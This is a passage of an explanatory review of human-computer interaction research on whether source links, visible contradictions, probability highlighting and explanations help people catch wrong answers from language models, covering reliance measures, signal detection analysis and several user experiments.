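# Interface cues that help people spot AI errors: sources, contradictions, probability highlighting and partial explanations

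## What are these cues, and how can we tell whether one helps?

People now use language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help settle many questions. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing an AI's suggested answer. These answers are sometimes wrong, and wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as right ones. The person has to judge whether the answer is right, usually without knowing the subject well. Researchers in human-computer interaction have tried to make this easier by adding cues to the interface. They have run experiments on four: links to sources, visible contradictions, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and explanations with part left out.

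Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Roughly half do, so the answer is no. If an AI replied only with a grammatical, confident sentence saying that more than two thirds do, a user couldn't detect the error from the wording.

A source cue is a link, citation or quoted passage that lets the user check an answer. Here it would be links to population statistics under the reply. A contradiction cue is a set of visible statements that cannot all be true. It could come from the model's own supporting paragraph. One wrong answer that Kim and colleagues used opened with "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Probability highlighting would colour parts of the reply by how uncertain the model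 was about each token (a word or piece of a word), so "yes" might appear in orange. A partial explanation would give the two population figures and leave the division to the user, while a full explanation would show every step to the conclusion. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments that compared partial explanations with full explanations and with no explanation. One used shortest paths through a network, and the other used spelling and grammar corrections.

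The cues require different things of the user. Links provide evidence from outside the model, but they help only users who are willing to spend the time and effort to check it (the verification cost). A contradiction is already in the text, but the user has to read carefully to notice it. Highlighting is based on the model's own calculations, not on evidence about Brazil, so it helps only to the extent that the model's uncertainty is high where its answer is wrong. Leaving out a step is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think for themselves before they accept a suggestion.

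### Four outcomes and one formula

In the simplest setting the AI gives one answer and the user accepts or rejects it. That leaves four possible outcomes, which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, name like this:

| | AI answer is right | AI answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
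| **User rejects** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance fills two of the four cells, and a person can be good at one and poor at the other.

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. Total accuracy, the share of all final decisions that are correct, then depends on three numbers:

total accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of AI answers that are right, a is the share of right answers the user accepts, and r is the share of wrong answers the user rejects. In an invented example, an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and the user accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. The user makes 74 correct decisions by accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones. Accepting every answer unread would have produced 80, because eight of the user's ten rejections were of right answers.

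With more than two options, the formula overstates the benefit of rejecting the model's answer, because a user can replace one wrong answer with another. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, observed this with four-option exam questions. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

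### How acceptance limits accuracy

How much a person accepts overall constrains the three numbers in the formula. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) worked out this constraint in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They separate the quantity of reliance, which is the share of all suggestions a person accepts, from its quality, which is how well the person chooses correct suggestions to accept.

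In their example, an AI is right on 7 questions out of 10 and a person accepts 7 of its suggestions. All ten decisions are correct if the person rejects the three wrong answers, but only four are correct if the person rejects three right ones. So an acceptance rate of 70% is compatible with any accuracy from 40% to 100%. A person who couldn't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones would, on average, accept 70% of each kind and make the correct decision 58% of the time.

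For someone in that position, expected accuracy follows a straight line:

expected accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A

where A is the share of suggestions accepted. (The invented user above sits on this line, at 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74.) As long as the AI is right more than half the time, the line slopes upwards. People can therefore raise their total accuracy just by accepting more, with no gain in judgement.

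A cue that merely makes people warier also lowers accuracy when the AI is usually right. Suppose the invented user becomes suspicious and accepts only 70% of right and wrong answers alike. Accepted errors fall from 18 to 14, which an experimenter could report as a reduction in overreliance, but total accuracy falls from 74% to 62%. Even a cue that lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the AI is right.

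Rejecting many suggestions also limits how accurate a person can be. If an AI is right 90 times in 100 and a person rejects 25 of its suggestions, at most ten of those can be errors. The person therefore rejects at least fifteen right answers, and the best possible score is 85. Schoeffer and colleagues put the general threshold at 2p − 1, where p is the AI's accuracy. With a 90% accurate AI, anyone who accepts less than 80% of its suggestions cannot beat it, however well they choose which ones to reject. Accepting too many suggestions doesn't rule out beating the AI in the same way, since someone who accepts 95 and rejects five errors scores 95. When the AI is good, a person can therefore make very few mistaken rejections if the two are to achieve complementarity, the hope that they will be more accurate together than either is alone.

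### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting less

Psychologists have a standard tool for pulling these two effects apart. Signal detection theory describes a person's yes-or-no judgements with two numbers, one for how well the person tells two kinds of case apart and one for a general lean towards yes or no. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive AI suggestions:

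d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. The first number, d′, measures discrimination and is zero for someone who treats right and wrong answers alike. The second, c, measures lean and is negative for someone inclined to accept answers and positive for someone inclined to reject them.

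The invented user has a d′ of zero both before and after growing suspicious, and only c changes, from −1.28 to −0.52. A cue that improved discrimination would raise d′. If the user still accepted 90% of right answers but only 60% of wrong ones, d′ would rise to about 1 and total accuracy to 80%. Accepting every answer would be just as accurate, because the AI is already right four times in five, and that makes it a hard benchmark for any cue to beat.

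Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included spotting skin cancer, faked videos and deceptive hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first judgement, people rejected wrong advice in 80% of cases but accepted correct advice in only 34%. Measuring only their response to wrong advice would therefore make their judgement look better than it was. The researchers conclude that people are not good enough at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and also lean too far towards their own first answer.

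This seems slightly at odds with the claim by Vasconcelos and colleagues that overreliance is the most frequent error in experiments of this kind. But the two may well be compatible, because Berger and colleagues' percentages cover people who already held a contrary view, and people with no view of their own have less reason to resist.

A tendency to reject AI answers is not always a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same mathematics to people who check AI-written work, counting a corrected error as a hit and a needlessly changed true statement as a false alarm. It treats over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. Total accuracy ignores the stakes because it counts a missed error and a rejected right answer as equally bad, and in a hospital or a courtroom they may not be.

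### What the common summary numbers hide

Many studies report simpler measures than two separate acceptance rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported final accuracy and eight reported average agreement with the AI. Questionnaires about trust or confidence were also common. Each of these measures can miss a cue's effect.

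Average agreement can stay almost still while both of its parts move. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the AI was wrong half the time. When people saw bare answers, they agreed with the AI 72.7% of the time on average, and with links to sources added they agreed 70.8% of the time. On that measure the links did next to nothing. Split by correctness, the figures look quite different:

| | Bare answer | Answer with sources |
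|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Total accuracy | 44.5% | 52.6% |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones, because the study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong. In signal detection terms, adding sources raised d′ from about −0.33 to 0.15 and hardly changed c, so almost the whole effect was on people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the formula gives a gain at these rates whatever the share of right answers.

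Agreement with the AI also doesn't show whether a user followed it or would have given the same answer anyway, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Reported trust can easily differ from reliance, which is a behavior rather than an attitude. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. A product team that chose among cues by user satisfaction could also discard the one that worked. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs on 199 people and found that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

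Most people ultimately care about total accuracy, but it too can hide opposite behaviours. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right 70 times in 100 and a user who accepts half its suggestions at random, for an accuracy of 50%. One intervention makes the user accept only 30 suggestions, all of them correct. The user catches all 30 errors but also rejects 40 correct suggestions, for an accuracy of 60%. A second intervention makes the user accept 90 suggestions and reject ten correct ones. That user catches no errors but is also 60% accurate, so the two interventions would look equally good if a paper reported only accuracy.

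An easy remedy is for every study to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, and to derive its other measures from those two rates.

### The model's calibration and the user's

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answer is right, and it can describe either a model or its users. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it assigns 70% probability are right 70% of the time. A user is well calibrated about the AI if the same is true of the answers they feel 70% sure of. Users can be badly calibrated even when the model is well calibrated, because ordinary chatbots show the text but not the probabilities.

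Steyvers and colleagues read the probabilities out of three language models, then showed people each model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, users were clearly overconfident in the AI, and their calibration was much worse than the model's. The researchers also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the users between 0.59 and 0.60. The models therefore contained some usable information about errors, but most of it did not reach the people reading the answers. Probability highlighting is an attempt to show them this information.

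A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help people spot errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong because it is the same for all of them. To work as a cue, confidence has to differ between right and wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a less accurate AI can leave its user better off than a more accurate one, provided its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

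Even then, better-informed users may not make better decisions, since knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no better one. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at trials where the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence ("I am not sure" for shaky answers, "I am sure" for firm ones), they found that users' calibration and discrimination improved but their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions did not.

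### The usual experiment

Most of the evidence on these cues comes from one type of study, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues is a good example. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept 308 of them after exclusions. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional AI that the instructions described as a prototype. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies by asking ChatGPT to justify the right answer to each question and, separately, the wrong one. They randomized whether the replies included explanations and links. Participants could click the links but were told not to search the web themselves, and they got no feedback on whether they or Theta had been right.

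Prepared replies ensure that every participant sees the same errors, and making the AI wrong half the time produces plenty of errors to measure. If the AI were right 95% of the time, a participant who answered eight questions would often see no errors.

With a half-and-half split, p is one half, so the slope 2p − 1 of the line above is zero. In such an experiment, a cue that makes people reject more answers overall, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, does not change total accuracy. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same cue would lower accuracy by six points for every ten points of lost acceptance. A reader can recompute this with a more realistic p, but that assumes people would treat a mostly reliable AI just as they treated Theta, and after some experience with it they might not.

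The participants are another limitation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, with an average of about 309 participants, and seven simulated the AI. In 20 of the 22, people gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. This two-step design lets researchers distinguish people who switched to the AI's answer from those who already agreed with it. But it also makes people think before they see the AI's suggestion, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing that few chatbots require. Kim and colleagues showed the question and the AI's reply together, which is closer to ordinary use but doesn't show what each person would have answered alone.

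Treating reliance as a choice to accept or reject one answer simplifies how people use chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people use them over many turns, take one sentence of a reply and ignore the next, and ask for advice that has no agreed right answer. They suggest measures such as how much of the AI's text the user keeps in the final draft, or whether the user reached their goal. But the experiments on the four cues have mostly used questions with a checkable answer.

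Expert users with a stake in the outcome can behave very differently from crowd workers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) put 23 experienced trivia players into live matches with real AI teammates, whose strengths the players could learn as the games went on. Teams recorded their own answer, saw two AI suggestions, then chose a final answer. They did better than either the humans or the AI alone. By the researchers' count, they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from a right suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable with the 68% to 78% of wrong answers that Kim and colleagues' participants accepted, because the questions, the players' knowledge and the way of counting all differ. But they are a reason to be cautious about applying crowd-work results to people who know their subject.

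## Why does a full explanation often fail to expose a wrong answer?

Showing people an AI's full reasons is meant to help them catch its mistakes, because a wrong answer should rest on bad reasons that a reader can spot. In early experiments, people who saw explanations did become more accurate. However, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was much better at the task than its users. In one of them, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI managed 87%, and people with the AI's help reached 75%. With a gap that wide, people could have become more accurate just by accepting more of the AI's answers without checking them.

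Bansal and colleagues therefore ran a test in which the AI was about as good as its users. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words in the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

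The explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, for example, people were 89% accurate when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% accurate when they also saw its reasons. But on beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Highlights chosen by a human instead of a program did no better.

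Book reviews were an exception, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. The researchers suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and began to trust it less.

### Two accounts of the failure

Earlier researchers had proposed that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and so don't examine the reasons it gives.

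Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people make a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. They can accept the AI's answer with no effort and risk an error, or make the effort to check it and perhaps avoid the error. If checking an explanation takes as much work as answering the question, the explanation gives people no new reason to check, and some will go on accepting answers without checking them. More people will check if the explanation makes checking much easier.

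The accounts make different predictions about explanations that are difficult to use. If people treat explanations as signs of competence, they should accept more wrong answers when shown a difficult explanation, because it still looks competent. If people weigh costs and benefits, such an explanation should not affect how many wrong answers they accept. The cost-benefit account also predicts that people will check more when a right answer is worth more to them.

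### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the one that could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot tests. In the main explanation condition, a highlighted path ran from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

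| What the researchers varied | Comparison | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size | Highlighted path or suggestion alone | No difference in 10×10 and 25×25 mazes, lower with the path in 50×50 mazes |
| Format | Highlighted path or written directions | Lower with the highlighted path in 25×25 and 50×50 mazes |
| Format | Written directions or suggestion alone | No difference at any size |
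| Payment per correct maze | $0.50 or $0.01 | Lower with the higher payment, in 50×50 mazes |

The first row fits the cost-benefit account fairly well. Finding the exit of a small maze takes little more effort than following the highlighted path, while in a large maze the path saves a long search. The researchers also expected an effect in the medium mazes but did not find one, perhaps because those mazes were still too easy. Total accuracy also rose in the large mazes, so people were not catching errors just by rejecting everything.

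The payment result shows that overreliance depends partly on incentives. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, checking every answer raises a person's expected earnings by at most a fifth of a cent per maze at the low rate, but by up to ten cents at the high rate. Many experiments with crowd workers pay little for accuracy, so they may show more overreliance than the same people would display in a decision they cared about.

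In an exploratory study, the researchers made the error as obvious as they could by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Participants accepted none of the wrong answers in this condition. Only 15 people took part, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an answer once they can see that it is wrong.

The last study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People therefore valued the effort an explanation saved, even in medium mazes, where the explanation had not reduced the number of errors they accepted.

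The written directions, a long list such as "left, up, right", are the most direct test of the competence account. Participants had to map them onto the maze themselves. If any explanation increased overreliance by acting as a sign of competence, it should have been this one, but overreliance did not increase.

However, Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed features that build trust. They gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions" and said nothing about its accuracy. A list of directions also sounds much less expert than a fluent paragraph. So the experiment shows that an explanation doesn't always raise acceptance, but a more impressive one still might. Unusually, every wrong answer also came with a visible flaw in its explanation.

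### Can the reader check the answer from the explanation?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people check the answer. They compare the maze to computer science problems that are slow to solve but quick to check once someone proposes a solution, which in the maze is the highlighted path. The AI finds a path and the person checks it, so the two can be more accurate together than either alone, even if the AI is the weaker of the two.

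Most explanations in the research literature show which words or facts influenced the model. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer praises the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible. Because the highlighted words are positive, even a careful reader who doesn't place too much trust in the AI can accept the wrong answer. By contrast, if an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence.

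An explanation can also lead readers to reject a right answer, if they notice that the model gave a poor reason for it. Even when readers can check an explanation, they may not learn the right answer. If the AI's path goes through a wall, they can see that the route fails but not which exit is correct. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them would help little, because readers would need to compare all three.

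Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable when the results were already known. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as a case where the AI alone would have done better, though they noted that the AI's exact accuracy had not been reported.

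### Easy decisions and hard ones

A result from Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) appears to contradict the maze experiments. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, they asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or physician. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced its suggestion. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they answered without the AI.

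On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than people without them. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers. In the mazes, by contrast, explanations helped only when the task was hard.

Much of the conflict comes from two meanings of "hard". A large maze is hard because it takes more effort than a small one, but it still has one clear solution and anyone can recognise a wall. A biography is hard when it could plausibly describe two professions, even though it takes no longer to read than an easy one. Highlighting "patients" and "hospital" doesn't help a reader decide between a surgeon and a physician unless they already have a fairly good idea of the answer. Fok and Weld's argument covers both results, because the highlighted path lets people check the answer in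 a maze of any size, while the highlighted words help only readers who could have judged the biography alone.

In the easy cases, highlighted words reduced overreliance but highlighted paths did not. The small mazes may have left little room for improvement, because Vasconcelos and colleagues kept only mazes that every pretester solved. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' participants followed some wrong suggestions even on the easiest biographies.

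The evidence from the biographies is also weaker. The effect of highlights varied with difficulty to a statistically significant degree for acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.039), but not for accuracy on those questions (p = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, they found no significant difference between people with and without highlights in any group. They analysed only the AI's wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether highlights also changed how often people accepted right ones.

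Many of the decisions people want an AI's help with, such as an uncertain diagnosis, are hard in the same way as the biographies. If Zhang and colleagues are right, explanations of the model's inner workings will help least with the decisions people most want help with.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. Most recent experiments have found either the pattern Bansal and colleagues reported or no effect.

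In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, supplied predictions and explained them in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations left overall accuracy about the same. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Participants had almost no way to check the predictions, since nobody can confirm from a student's study hours and family background that the student will pass.

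*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) deliberately gave participants no way to verify the answer. It reports that both the model's reasoning and explanations written afterwards made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. Only explanations that argued for both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The cost-benefit account alone doesn't explain these increases, because it predicts that a useless explanation won't change how often people accept the AI's answer, as happened with the written directions in the mazes. Fluent prose seems to have an effect that a list of directions lacks, perhaps because it sounds competent or because its arguments persuade people who read them carefully. At least some of Marusich and colleagues' participants probably read the explanations, because the rise in acceptance tapered off when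 the explanations became extremely persuasive.

Accepting AI advice more often isn't always harmful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on used-car prices in which the AI was right 75% of the time. Explanations made the 240 participants follow both correct and incorrect advice more often, and overall accuracy rose.

Explanations may do less harm when evidence is close at hand. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two supporting documents one click away on the same screen. Participants could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research:

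| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the AI's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right verdict | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The difference in reading was statistically significant, but the differences in how people used the verdicts were not. People treated the explanation partly as a substitute for the documents. This did little harm here, perhaps because most people still opened at least one document, but it could do more if an explanation misreported its evidence.

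Other recent studies suggest that people are poor at checking a model's reasoning, even when they try. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested explanations with flawed steps and found that people caught fewer errors when they agreed with the model and trusted it more. They were especially likely to miss omissions, possibly because readers fill gaps in an argument without noticing. In a small study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing its explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.67% of the time at both stages.

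People also don't seem to know which explanations help them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several ways of laying out a model's reasoning. Participants were most likely to report errors in correct reasoning when using the layouts they rated best for checking. A format that feels easy to check could therefore increase underreliance.

### Trust and shifted responsibility

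Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to measure the impression of competence directly. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their judgments in response to an AI's answer. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its data so that it was wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

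The researchers counted how often a person abandoned a right first answer for a wrong AI suggestion, which they call a negative consultation. This is narrower than overreliance because it leaves out people whose first answer was already wrong. Participants made an average of 1.0 of these harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones, so switching to the AI's suggestion hurt more often than it helped.

After the twelve decisions, participants rated how transparent and how competent the AI had seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how these ratings were related to harmful switches. Higher perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.255, where zero means no association). But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and more responsibility assigned to the AI, both of which were linked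 to more harmful switches. These indirect associations were +0.211 through competence and +0.217 through responsibility, so overall, higher perceived transparency was associated with more harmful switches (+0.173).

If these links are causal, both accounts are partly right, because seeing how the AI works helps people find errors but also makes them less inclined to look. But people rated the AI after making their decisions, so those who had followed it may have rated it as competent to justify their choice to themselves. The researchers did assign the explanations at random, and these had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200. Matschak and colleagues also emphasise that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switches but not helpful ones. Yet people who found the AI transparent switched to its answers more often, whether those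 answers were right or wrong. The total association between perceived transparency and helpful switches was +0.174, almost exactly the same as for harmful ones.

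## Do links to sources help people catch wrong answers?

An AI's explanation comes from the same model as its answer, so both can contain the same mistake. A link usually leads to something the model didn't write, so a user who opens it has a better chance of noticing the mistake. But links also make an answer look well researched, and a user who never opens them may trust the answer more, whether it is right or wrong.

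### Watching people use ChatGPT

Before running their experiment with the fictional AI "Theta", Kim and colleagues held hour-long video calls with 16 people, who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Each person answered three questions, such as whether Paris has hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo, or how many grains of rice land on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles with every square. Participants could send any number of messages and open any links in the replies, but the researchers asked them not to search the web. Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up messages, such as a request for sources or a claim that ChatGPT was wrong.

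In the first round, ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in nine of those. The follow-up messages rarely changed participants' answers, which stayed the same in 44 of the 47 cases where they went through a question a second time.

Checking sources looked more useful. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer despite a wrong reply from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. One participant at first accepted ChatGPT's total for the rice question, then checked the sources and realised that the total was based on the wrong board size. But in four other cases, people checked the sources and still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

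Sixteen people are too few to establish how much sources help. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher probably also made them unusually careful. They clicked links 64% of the time when they had them, compared with 26% in the online experiment that followed.

### Links and explanations compared

For that experiment, Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory. They wrote 32 based on facts from two National Geographic children's books, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. Theta's replies were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links. Each of the 308 participants saw one reply of each of the eight possible kinds. Replies with links had three each, taken from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models.

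The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct. The last two columns give the corresponding d′ (discrimination) and c (lean, where negative means towards accepting).

| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Both together | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
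| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Links mostly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mostly made people more willing to accept the answer. The effect of links differed significantly between Theta's right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). However, the rise in reliance on right answers, from 67.2% to 73.4%, was not significant by itself, so there is stronger evidence that links reduce overreliance than that they reduce underreliance.

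Links were less helpful against wrong answers when an explanation came with them. People caught 31.8% of the errors with links alone and 23.1% with both. Kim and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make people less inclined to look at the sources, though the difference in clicking was small and only marginally significant. People accepted the most right answers when they had both, so links alone could give lower total accuracy if the AI is much more accurate than its users. (Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers also contradicted themselves, which is a cue in its own right.)

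When Theta was wrong, participants did best with links to mostly accurate pages, but even then they were right less than a third of the time. Tossing a coin would have given the right answer half the time, because each question had two options.

Participants were also more confident when they saw links. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, their average confidence in their final answers was 4.92 on a seven-point scale without links and 5.43 with them. Accuracy rose too, but about two thirds of the answers given with links were still wrong. Links also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, though less so when Theta was wrong.

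### Reading the sources or just seeing them

Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study (189 of 308) never clicked a link. Another 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that had links, and the other 74 clicked in some of them. Participants clicked about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong, so errors did not noticeably prompt people to check.

People who clicked did better, especially on wrong answers. This table combines replies with and without explanations:

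| | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reply had no links | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Reply had links, user clicked none | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Reply had links, user clicked at least one | 81.7% | 37.0% |

The researchers randomised which replies had links, but participants chose whether to click, so the gap between 24.2% and 37.0% doesn't reliably measure the benefit of opening a source. Those who clicked may have been more careful or better informed, or may already have doubted the answer, and any of these could have made them more accurate without the source. The gap could also understate the benefit if people clicked mainly on questions they found especially hard.

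Participants who clicked a source link also rated Theta's justification lower, but the reason is again unclear. They may have clicked because the justification seemed weak, or thought less of it after reading the source. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly prompting some people to open a link.

The comparison between replies with and without links does not have this problem. When Theta was wrong, links raised accuracy by about eight percentage points, from 19.5% to 27.4%. Participants clicked a link in only a quarter of their decisions on these replies. If the whole gain came from those decisions, clicking must have raised accuracy on them by about 32 points, from roughly 5%. It seems unlikely that the people who bothered to check would have done so badly without links. So links may also have helped people who didn't click, perhaps by making them think for longer.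 Sampling error could also explain part of the discrepancy.

People spent longer on replies with links. When replies had no explanation, the average time rose from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes for wrong answers and from 1.05 to 1.24 minutes for right ones. People probably spent some of the extra time on wrong answers resolving conflicts between Theta and the sources. In written comments, 45 participants said they went against Theta when the links contradicted it.

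Other comments suggest that the mere presence of links influenced people. Several found answers with links more credible, and 29 reported going against Theta because it had given no links. One called missing links "a red flag". Every participant saw some replies with links and some without, so those without may have looked worse by comparison. Users of a search engine that attaches links to every answer would not see that contrast and might react less to links.

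Even participants who opened at least one source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. This may be partly because a link leads to a whole page. For the question about Brazil's share of South America's population, one set of links went to general population pages, where a reader would have to find two figures and divide one by the other.

### What if the sources are bad?

As far as Kim and colleagues could check, all the sources in this experiment were real and relevant, and most of their information was accurate. This was true even for wrong answers, although the researchers got those links by asking Perplexity AI why the wrong answer was correct. Participants who read the sources therefore had a fair chance of finding evidence against the error. Kim and colleagues warn that worthless or broken links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

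Two other experiments looked at bad links, but both measured trust rather than whether people accepted wrong answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the cited pages came from a Google search for the answer; for others, the researchers picked them at random from the pages found for earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as numbers, and people had to hover over a number to see the web address.

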